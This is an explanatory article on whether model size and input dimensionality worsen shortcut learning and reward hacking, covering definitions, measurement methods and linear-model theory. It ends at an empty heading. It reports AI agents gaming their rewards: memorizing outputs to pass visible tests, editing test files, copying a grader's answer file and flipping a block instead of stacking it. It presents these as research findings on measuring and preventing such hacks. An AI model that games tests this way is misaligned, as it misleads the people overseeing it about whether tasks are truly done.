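# Model size, input dimensionality and reward hacking through shortcut learning

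## Shortcuts, proxy rewards and the ways a model can be large

Reward hacking means raising a score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, to improve a measured quantity, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or the points it collects in a simulator. This quantity is usually a substitute for something harder to measure, so a model can score well while failing at the real task. Often it does so by relying on a simple feature of its input that is only correlated with the right answer, which researchers call shortcut learning.

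It is not obvious whether increasing model size or input dimensionality reduces or worsens reward hacking through shortcuts. A model with more parameters can represent more of what its designers intended, but it can also represent more shortcuts. Similarly, an image with more pixels contains both more evidence about its subject and more accidental patterns.

### A bird and its background

The usual example of a shortcut comes from a dataset of birds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95 percent of the waterbirds were placed on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network can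 therefore label nearly all the training images correctly from the background alone. The standard network in the 2019 experiment was right on 97.3 percent of test images on average, but on only 60.0 percent in the group it handled worst.

The bird's bill and feathers are core features here because they determine the right answer. The background is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails where the correlation does not hold, as with a gull in a bamboo forest.

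Nothing in the pictures themselves shows that the water is spurious. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, makes this point about the same example. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed that training data can leave open which rule a network should learn. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source, did not reveal this because location worked there too. When the researchers moved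 the shapes around, accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

### A robot that closes its eyes

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions instead of labeled answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The model that chooses the actions is called the policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its designers want a clean office but have no perfect measure of one, so they reward the robot for not seeing any messes, and it can earn that reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning.

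The proxy reward is the score that training raises in place of what the designers want. Here, it is the absence of visible messes. The true reward is what the designers want, a clean office. Researchers cannot fully measure the true reward in experiments, so they use a stronger measure than the proxy to stand in for it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward.

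Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy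 is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but this result doesn't show how often training leads to a hack.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that this policy leads to. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as the cars move as human drivers would drive them. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

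### What the two have in common, and where they part

For both the bird classifier and the robot, training rewards a measurable proxy that several rules satisfy equally well. Geirhos and colleagues drew the connection themselves, describing reward functions as full of unexpected shortcuts. One of their examples is a Tetris program that paused the game so that it would never lose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as one of compression. An evaluator reduces many aspects of quality to one score, so quite different behaviors, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, can score the same. Which behavior training produces then depends on which is easier to learn or to find by chance.

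Shortcut learning and reward hacking differ in what breaks the correlation. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images and picks up whatever correlations the set contains, so its shortcut does harm later, when it is given a different kind of image. An agent's actions help determine what it encounters next, and training pushes it toward whatever scores well, including situations nobody considered when choosing the proxy. Training itself can therefore break the correlation that made the proxy useful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

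The two problems also occur together. Many language models are trained against a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict human judgments and supplies the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues recount that human raters tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The reward model has then learned a shortcut from fixed data, and the policy, the language model being trained, hacks the reward by padding its answers. The question about size therefore applies to both the reward model and the policy, and there is no reason to assume that the answer is the same for each.

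### The conjecture of 2016

The suggestion that dimensionality matters goes back to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), which lists "abstract rewards" among the sources of reward hacking. A sophisticated reward has to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether someone has met a goal. Neural networks will probably have to learn these concepts, and small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network. A learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension," because training pushes the policy toward high values.

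This was a conjecture of a few sentences, with no experiment behind it. It concerns the space over which the reward is defined, not the number of parameters. Another entry in the same list, "complicated systems," is closer to a claim about model size. According to that entry, a workable hack should be more likely to exist when the agent and its available strategies are more complex, much as a longer program is more likely to contain bugs. Wang and colleagues have since restated the worry using a third meaning of dimension. In their version, what people care about (truthfulness, tone, safety and so on) is high-dimensional, and the trouble comes from reducing it to a single number.

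### What "scale" runs together

Talk of scale tends to mix at least five quantities: parameters, data, input dimensions, possible outputs and the amount of optimization.

Model size here means the number of trainable parameters, as distinct from capability, which is how well a model performs tasks. The two usually rise together, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, caution that larger models do not always make more capable agents. A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. Different rules can then reach zero training error, so training error no longer helps to choose between them. For example, an overparameterized bird classifier can fit its training images by recognizing the bird, or by relying on the background and memorizing the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues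 (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, point out that which rule the model learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency toward some solutions over others that comes from its design and training procedure.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. They built images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a car or truck below, either of which was enough to determine the label. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. On synthetic data, the networks used the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. These datasets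 were designed to bring out the effect, and the researchers conjecture that the same happens with natural data.

The amount of training data can push in the other direction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its data. A rule then has a total cost of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. The background rule has a small L and a larger D. The bird rule becomes the cheaper one once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. With invented figures, if the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per image, the switch comes at 2,000 images. It never comes if the background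 predicts the label as well as the bird does, because then there is nothing to save. Nor is more data always safer. With enough of it, the theory predicts a further switch, to complicated cues that reveal where an image came from and that fail on images from anywhere new. In tests on colored digits with watermarks, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. Geirhos and colleagues had been less hopeful about data, observing that a dataset many times larger usually keeps its systematic biases. The formula has room for that too, if the larger dataset contains almost no exceptions to the shortcut.

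Input dimensionality is how many numbers describe one input. The digit-and-vehicle images, at 64 by 32 pixels with three color values each, have 6,144. This count can overstate how many independent ways the images vary. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of independent directions of variation in common image datasets and found very few compared with the number of pixels. Enlarging a photograph increases its input dimensionality but adds hardly any information, so an experiment that adds pixels tests something different from one that adds independent features.

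Models also differ in how many outputs they can choose from. In two of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, the agent picks from three actions in one and eighteen in the other. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from its whole vocabulary, which for Llama-3 is about 128,000 tokens according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). For a sequence of two tokens, that allows about 16 billion combinations.

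The final factor is the amount of optimization, meaning how long or how hard training optimizes for the reward. It can change while the parameter count stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a variant of V3 with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from the hack rates of different models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" to cover model size, training steps, and the action and observation spaces, but they varied each one separately.

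### Two opposed expectations

Many researchers expect larger models to hack rewards more, because finding an exploit takes skill. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what was intended. Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable models hack more and often found that they did. Wang and colleagues treat this as an established pattern that their theory has to explain.

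A better model might instead be better at learning what its designers intended. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Scores dropped on the hidden tests even for the strongest model, but they dropped less for stronger models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of the abstractions behind the specification. They describe the weaker models as smaller, but they ordered the models by score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the result is about capability and only indirectly about parameter count.

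Both expectations can be right in different settings, depending largely on whether the exploit or the intended task is harder to learn. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking was difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over. That exploit took very little skill, and a weak agent could find it before learning to stack. But the reward would have given a stronger agent no incentive to stack either, since flipping put the bottom face at about the same height. The coding agents, unlike the arm, had a description of the task in words. Extra capability can bring a model closer to the designers' intent only if the model gets information about that intent from something other than the flawed reward.

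## How shortcut use and reward hacking are measured

Researchers measure shortcut use and reward hacking in several ways, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about the effect of model size. For classifiers, they test whether the model depends on a known spurious feature. For models trained on a reward, they compare the model's score with better evidence of what it did.

### Error in the worst group

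The most common measure for classifiers is worst-group error. Researchers sort the test examples into groups by label and spurious feature, which for the bird dataset gives four groups, one for each kind of bird on each kind of background. They work out the error rate in every group and report the highest:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(predicted label ≠ correct label | group g).

Many papers instead report worst-group accuracy, which is 1 minus the worst-group error. The standard bird network of 2019 had a worst-group error of 40.0 percent. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that a model relies on the spurious feature.

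But a group can be hard for reasons other than a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues note that one group in a real dataset may have more wrong labels than another, so they also built artificial data whose groups differed only in whether the core and spurious features agreed, and checked what happened when they replaced the spurious feature with noise. The worst group may also differ between models, so *Out of Spuriousity* also reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, which is the same for every model.

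Accuracy is a noisy measure when groups are small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some of the validation sets, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, had only two examples per minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

The measure also requires someone to name the spurious features in advance, and each extra two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. The UrbanCars benchmark, which *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses, has two labels and two such features, the background and an object near the car, which makes eight groups. Ten spurious features would make 2,048, so the measure becomes impractical for high-dimensional inputs with many possible shortcuts.

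### Inputs whose features disagree

A more direct test uses only inputs whose core and spurious features point to different labels, such as a gull in a forest. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, uses the term bias-conflicting accuracy for

P(predicted label = correct label | the features disagree).

The best-known benchmark of this type, from 2019, combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers usually summarize the results as a shape bias,

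shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show how much this ratio hides. A model that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent, and so does a model that names them in 80 and 20 percent. A larger model could therefore get much better at recognizing both without any change in the ratio. The ratio can also rise only because a model got worse at textures.

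Kim and colleagues found problems with the images too. In one, an elephant's texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognizable, so the answer "elephant" is poor evidence of a preference for texture. The benchmark also counts only a short list of labels. If a model ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but only "cat" is on the list, the benchmark records "cat." Kim and colleagues instead test shape and texture on separate images and score each by how high the correct label ranks among all the labels.

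Even with perfect images, a conflict test only shows which feature a model follows when the two indicate different classes. It does not measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each feature, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out.

### Swapping the core feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure reliance on the spurious feature without dividing the data into groups. Take a picture of a boat on a blue background. Its core feature x is the boat, its spurious feature s is the background, and its label g is "boat." Now replace the boat with x̃, the foreground of an unrelated picture, such as a truck. The measure compares the model's output f on the altered picture with the original label:

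C = Cov(f(x̃, s), g).

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The truck is unrelated to the original label, so if the output still favors "boat," the background must be the cause. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

Bombari and Mondelli also relate C to performance when foregrounds and backgrounds vary independently. If the outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on such pictures is at least

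2 − 2√(1 − C²).

A C of 0.6, for example, implies an error of at least 0.4.

The measure requires cleanly separating the core feature from the spurious one, which is easy in composed images and much harder in a paragraph of text. A C of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores the background, because the background's effects may cancel out on average. And C grows with the scale of the outputs, so comparing models of different sizes requires putting their outputs on the same scale first.

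### Gaps between the score and the real result

For models trained on a reward, the basic procedure is the one Pan and colleagues used: train on the proxy reward, then evaluate on the true reward. If both have the same scale, the gap is

J_proxy(π) − J_true(π).

The proxy and true reward are often measured in different units, and subtracting, say, a carbon target from an average speed is meaningless. In those cases, researchers can check whether the true reward falls while the proxy rises, or whether the true reward falls below that of a base policy, the threshold Laidlaw and colleagues use. Both approaches use averages, so a policy that cheats on some tasks can go undetected if it improves on many others.

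*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, both based on a judge's scores from 0 to 10. The judge scored answers from models that take both images and text, before and after reinforcement learning. The Reward-Oracle Gap is the average change in score and, despite its name, does not include the proxy reward. The Worse Rate is the share of answers whose score fell. In one configuration, the average score rose by 0.22 points even though 26.4 percent of the answers scored lower.

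In programming, the usual substitute for the true reward is a set of tests that the agent never sees:

Δ = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. They add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets of tests.

A large Δ can have different causes. One agent produced a C compiler that was really a table of memorized outputs, and it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Another agent's database passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the held-out ones because its commands worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the second case deliberate, but both count toward Δ. When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, Δ is almost the same as the held-out failure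 rate, so a smaller Δ for stronger models shows little more than that they write better programs.

Held-out tests also produce both false positives and false negatives. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems along with test files the agents could read and edit. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, while some programs that relied on crude guesses passed all the visible and held-out tests. Other programs contained memorized answers but failed the visible tests, so a researcher who inspected only passing programs would have missed them.

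### Hack rates

The hack rate is the number of hacks divided by the number of attempts. The hard part is deciding what counts as a hack and what counts as an attempt.

The simplest rule comes from Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*. A model receives some numbers and a target and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt is a hack when

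R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

Checking the arithmetic costs almost nothing and leaves no room for opinion, which is the point of using such a simple task.

Researchers have to choose thresholds when scores are partial. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, count a program as a hack if its proxy score is at least 0.8 and its true score is below 0.1. If the proxy score is that high but the true score is between 0.1 and 0.8, they call the program "narrow-honest." A program that passes 95 percent of the proxy tests and 12 percent of the full tests is therefore narrow-honest, but a slightly higher true-score threshold would make it a hack.

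Other rules are based on the agent's actions instead of the result. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), one agent had to search a log for certain records, but it found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. The answers were correct, so the Countdown-Code rule would not count this as a hack. Thaman's rules do, because they flag any reading of the folder containing that file. The benchmark reports correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both correct and an exploit.

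The hack rate also depends on which runs are counted. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 20.8 percent across all runs of the model Kimi K2.5, but 46.8 percent among the runs that had logged at least one experiment, which were fewer than half. Longer attempts also give an agent more chances to hack. An agent with an independent 10 percent chance of hacking in each game has about a 27 percent chance of hacking at least once in three games.

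A plain hack rate also doesn't separate what training caused from what the model did already. For this purpose Yao and colleagues introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate:

NRFR = P(the trained model's answer is a hack | its proxy reward is higher than the starting model's).

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 answers are hacks, a rate of 30 percent. The proxy reward rose on 400 of the questions, and 200 of those answers are hacks. The NRFR is therefore 50 percent, which means hacks are more common among the answers whose reward rose than among all answers. Yao and colleagues interpret an NRFR above the ordinary hack rate as evidence that training actively creates failures. That interpretation is slightly too strong, because the NRFR doesn't measure whether the starting model's answer was any better. That answer may also have been a hack, but with a lower reward. Counting only questions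 where the reward rose also means that different questions are counted for each model. A large model that starts with high rewards has fewer answers left to improve.

### Environments with planted exploits

Instead of searching for hacks afterward, researchers can plant the exploits themselves and record when an agent uses one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, do this by adding a layer of software between an agent and an existing game. The layer passes on the agent's moves and gives it a simulated file system to explore. For each planted exploit h there is a function

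h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

In the word game Wordle, for example, a hidden file contains the answer, and the software flags any agent that opens it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a planted bug lets the agent put a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can find and read its opponent's instructions, or edit a file that feeds text to the opponent. Roth and colleagues can adjust how hard an exploit is to find, from telling the agent where the file is to encrypting it and placing it among decoys. They report the share of trajectories, or series of games, with at least one hack, and the win rate in games without hacks. This win rate is meant to measure how well agents play without cheating, but if agents hack mostly when they are losing, the remaining games will be the easier ones.

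Prasad and colleagues plant shortcuts in data. In one task, an agent must predict a number from 50 features, and each row also includes a user or device identifier. Part of the number depends only on that identifier. Because the same identifiers appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can look this part up. The hidden test has new identifiers, so the lookup fails there. An honest solution is always available, so the benchmark measures whether agents choose the shortcut, not just whether they can find it.

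Automatic flags are consistent, but they catch only exploits that someone anticipated. They also don't measure intent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Such accidents would inflate the hack rates of small models in particular.

### Models as judges

Where no automatic check exists, researchers often ask a language model to decide whether an attempt was a hack. Gabor and colleagues found that this worked better than held-out tests on clear cases, although they tested it on only 12 confirmed hacks. Language models do worse on harder material. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 agent records covering 54 kinds of hack, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 percent of the hacks.

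Two judges can agree and both be wrong, and how often they agree depends on the task. Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs overall. But in a task with purely random labels, where the honest answer was that there was nothing to learn, one judge flagged 11.7 percent of runs and the other 21.0 percent. Agents there often read the test labels, and the judges had instructions not to count this unless the final solution used the labels, so a different instruction would have changed the hack rate.

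A judge's errors may also vary with the size of the model under test. Suppose a small and a large model both hack in 20 percent of attempts, but the large one does it more subtly. If the judge catches 90 percent of the crude hacks and 60 percent of the subtle ones, the measured rates will be 18 and 12 percent, and the large model will seem to hack less. Human checks of a sample can reveal this if the sample includes attempts the judge did not flag. Thaman audited an automatic classifier this way, with 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three false alarms and no missed hacks.

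### One set of results, three verdicts

Even with perfect measurements, people can disagree about which model does worse. Suppose a small model and a large model each attempt 100 tasks, and each task has a visible test. The small model passes 40 and truly solves 30, while the large model passes 95 and truly solves 80. Every solved task also counts as a pass. The large model therefore passes more tasks without solving them (15 versus 10), but these make up a smaller share of its passes (about 16% versus 25%).

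| Measure | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between passes and real solutions | 10 points | 15 points | Worse |
| Share of passes that are false | 25% | 16% | Better |
| True success | 30% | 80% | Much better |

The large model produces more false passes in total, which matters if each one does harm. But any given pass from it is more likely to be genuine, which matters to someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work. It also solves far more tasks. Readers could get a different impression of the effect of size depending on which of these numbers a paper reports, even if the number is accurate.

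A fourth measure, the share of unsolved tasks on which a model still passes the test, makes the large model look even worse. The small model failed to solve 70 tasks and passed the test on 10 of them, or 14 percent. The large model failed to solve only 20 and passed on 15, or 75 percent. The large model seems far more likely to cheat when it can't solve a task, but the tasks it fails to solve are probably harder, and may be of a kind that any model would be more likely to cheat on.

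### What a clean test of size requires

To attribute a difference to model size, researchers need models that differ in little else, such as one model family trained in several sizes on the same data with the same recipe. They also need several training runs per size, because a difference between two sizes may otherwise be due to chance. Each run uses a different random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

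*PolyPythias* (2025) comes close for ordinary language-model training, with five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each. Repeating runs at larger sizes is expensive. The original suite, *Pythia* (2023), trained one model per size because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Models of 410 million parameters are probably too weak for most of the agent tasks described above, so experiments on reward hacking usually start from larger released models and use fewer runs.

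The training history of those released models is a further complication. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses only models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard, because earlier training of this kind could hide or change the hacking under study. Thaman compares DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training but differ in all their later training, so the comparison is informative about that later training but not about size.

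Models also need an equal opportunity to exploit the reward, which means having the same tools, time and files and being able to get far enough to use them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives lack of opportunity as one possible reason why its briefly trained agents showed no hacking: "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack." Using identical tasks does not fully solve the problem, because the same task is harder for a small model, and Roth and colleagues found that hack rates mostly rise with difficulty. Gabor and colleagues also warn that a falling hack rate on a fixed benchmark may only mean that the hacking has moved to harder tasks. Testing a range of difficulties lets researchers compare model sizes both on the same tasks and on tasks that each model solves about equally often.

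Results should report capability separately from size, since it does not always rise with size. Comparing models without adjusting for capability shows how hacking changes as models get larger, while adjusting for it shows whether size matters in some other way. If larger models hack more because they are better at finding exploits, the adjusted comparison removes that effect, even though a developer who chose a larger model would experience it.

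Researchers also need to report the amount of optimization separately, because a large model may learn more from each training step and so reach the exploit sooner. Instead of comparing models at the same step, they can compare them at the same proxy reward, or at the same distance from their starting behavior, which is often measured by KL divergence. Either way, relying on a single stopping point is risky. In the main training run of Beigi and colleagues, the share of full tests passed peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. If two models of different sizes followed that curve at different speeds, a comparison at step 100 could measure one before the collapse and the other after it.

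## The theory of why spare capacity can favor a shortcut

When an overparameterized model follows a shortcut and memorizes the exceptions, those exceptions no longer push training away from the shortcut. Whether training leads to this solution depends on how hard it is to memorize the exceptions compared with using the core feature. Researchers have worked this out exactly for simple models, mostly ones whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features.

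### A linear model with room to memorize

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The label y is 1 or −1. The spurious attribute a is also 1 or −1, and it equals y in the majority of examples and −y in the minority. For the bird photographs, y would be the kind of bird and a the kind of background. The model receives only noisy readings of the two:

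x_core = y + noise of variance σ²_core

x_spu = a + noise of variance σ²_spu

x_noise = N random numbers, each of variance σ²_noise / N.

The noise features let a model memorize examples, even though they carry no information about the label. Long lists of random numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another, so adding a multiple of one example's noise list to the weights corrects the model's answer on that example and barely affects its answers on others. When N = 0, the model can't memorize examples this way.

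The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Training gives extra weight to errors on the minority, so that all four groups count equally. When N is much larger than the number of examples, infinitely many sets of weights classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps, then converges to the direction of the weights w that solve this problem:

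minimize ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and y_i (w · x_i) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. This minimum-norm solution already has to satisfy the constraint on every example, so giving the minority extra weight does not change the final solution in a model that can memorize everything.

The first half of Theorem 1 concerns large models. Write n_maj and n_min for the numbers of majority and minority examples, and p_maj for the majority's share. The conditions are

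p_maj ≥ 1 − 1/2001, n_min ≥ 100, σ²_core ≥ 1,

σ²_spu ≤ 1 / (16 log(100 n_maj)), σ²_noise ≤ n_maj / 600².

Under these conditions, for every N above some N₀, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. In the second half, the model with N = 0 has a worst-group error below 1/4 if p_maj = 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0, and both groups grow without limit.

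These conditions are strict. At most one example in 2,001 can be an exception, and there must be at least 100 exceptions, so the smallest dataset that qualifies has 200,100 examples. At that size, the variance of the spurious feature must be below about 0.004. The theorem also gives no value for N₀, so an engineer can't use it to determine how large is too large.

The small model's good result depends on the reweighting. In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, models of every size had high worst-group error without it. So the theorem explains how spare capacity can stop reweighting from correcting a shortcut, but it gives no reason to expect a small model to avoid the shortcut under ordinary training.

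It also doesn't separate model size from input dimensionality. This model has N + 2 inputs and N + 2 weights, so increasing N increases both.

### Counting what each rule has to memorize

The proof compares the norms of two kinds of solution. A model that uses the spurious feature and ignores the core feature can fit the whole majority with one weight, and then has to memorize the minority. Sagawa and colleagues show that some such model has a squared norm of at most

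γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²_noise,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. A model that uses the core feature and ignores the spurious one has to memorize some fixed fraction of all n examples, because the core feature is noisy in every group. Its squared norm is at least

γ₃ n / σ²_noise.

When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the model that uses the shortcut has the smaller norm, so training selects it. The full proof also covers models that mix the two features.

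Suppose there are 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority, and a spurious feature with no noise. A model that uses this feature as a shortcut gets all 2,700 majority examples right and has to memorize the other 300. Suppose also that the core feature has noise of variance 1, which gives it the wrong sign 15.9 percent of the time. A model that uses the core feature has to memorize about 476 examples, so the shortcut requires less memorization. If the groups are balanced instead, the shortcut requires memorizing 1,500 examples, while the core feature still requires only about 476. The two require equal memorization when the minority is 15.9 percent of the data.

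This example doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because its minority is about 200 times larger than the theorem allows. It also undercounts the memorization needed, because examples that the core feature classifies correctly by a small margin need some too.

Still, Sagawa and colleagues used almost the same numbers in their simulations. They had 3,000 examples, a 90 percent majority, and inputs made of 100 core numbers and 100 spurious ones. Each core number had noise of variance 100, so their average had noise of variance 1, and even the best rule based on them was wrong 15.9 percent of the time. The researchers kept the 200 inputs fixed and varied only the number of parameters. A model too small to fit all the training examples had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5 percent. In the largest models, worst-group error leveled off at around 55 percent, even though their average error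 was lower. With balanced groups, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error instead.

The number of examples a model must memorize also explains why discarding data can work where reweighting fails. Suppose an engineer discards all but 300 of the majority examples. A model that uses the shortcut still has to memorize 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorize only about 95. In simulations with data balanced this way, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average.

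### A perfect core feature can still lose

By this argument, a model would always use a core feature that had no noise, because it would need no memorization. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, objected that real classifiers use backgrounds even when the shape of the object fully determines the label. They built such a task from handwritten digits and a binary input that represented background color. The stronger the correlation between color and label in training, the worse a minimum-norm classifier did when they reversed the correlation. Their explanation, which they call geometric skew, is also based on norms. Fitting the few exceptions to the shortcut takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset with the core feature.

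Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their setup, the core feature is the label itself, and the shortcut is a second input that usually agrees with the label and is B times as large as the core feature. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. Because the shortcut is large, it needs only a small weight.

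Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 10, there are 10,000 inputs, and 100 training examples are exceptions. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the squared norm. Correcting the 100 exceptions through the noise adds about 0.04, because each correction can be spread across 10,000 random numbers, with only a tiny weight on each. Ignoring some interference between the noise patterns, the shortcut solution has a total squared norm of about 0.05, far smaller than that of the core feature, even though the core feature is perfect.

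The theorem of Puli and colleagues requires a large enough dataset of n examples in which fewer than a tenth are exceptions. If k is the number of exceptions, it also requires

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

with C₁ and C₂ constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The first condition compares the number of inputs with the number of exceptions, so a model can have room to memorize the exceptions without having nearly enough parameters to memorize the whole dataset. In one experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. It classified all the training examples correctly and fewer than 40 percent of the test examples, in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label.

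This result is a more direct warning about input dimensionality than Sagawa's theorem. Extra inputs that carry no information can lead training to favor a shortcut, provided they vary independently from one example to the next. But the result depends on the training objective. Puli and colleagues also proved that if there are fewer inputs than examples and every example must have the same margin, the only solution uses the core feature alone, so they designed loss functions that push training toward equal margins.

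### A setting in which more parameters help

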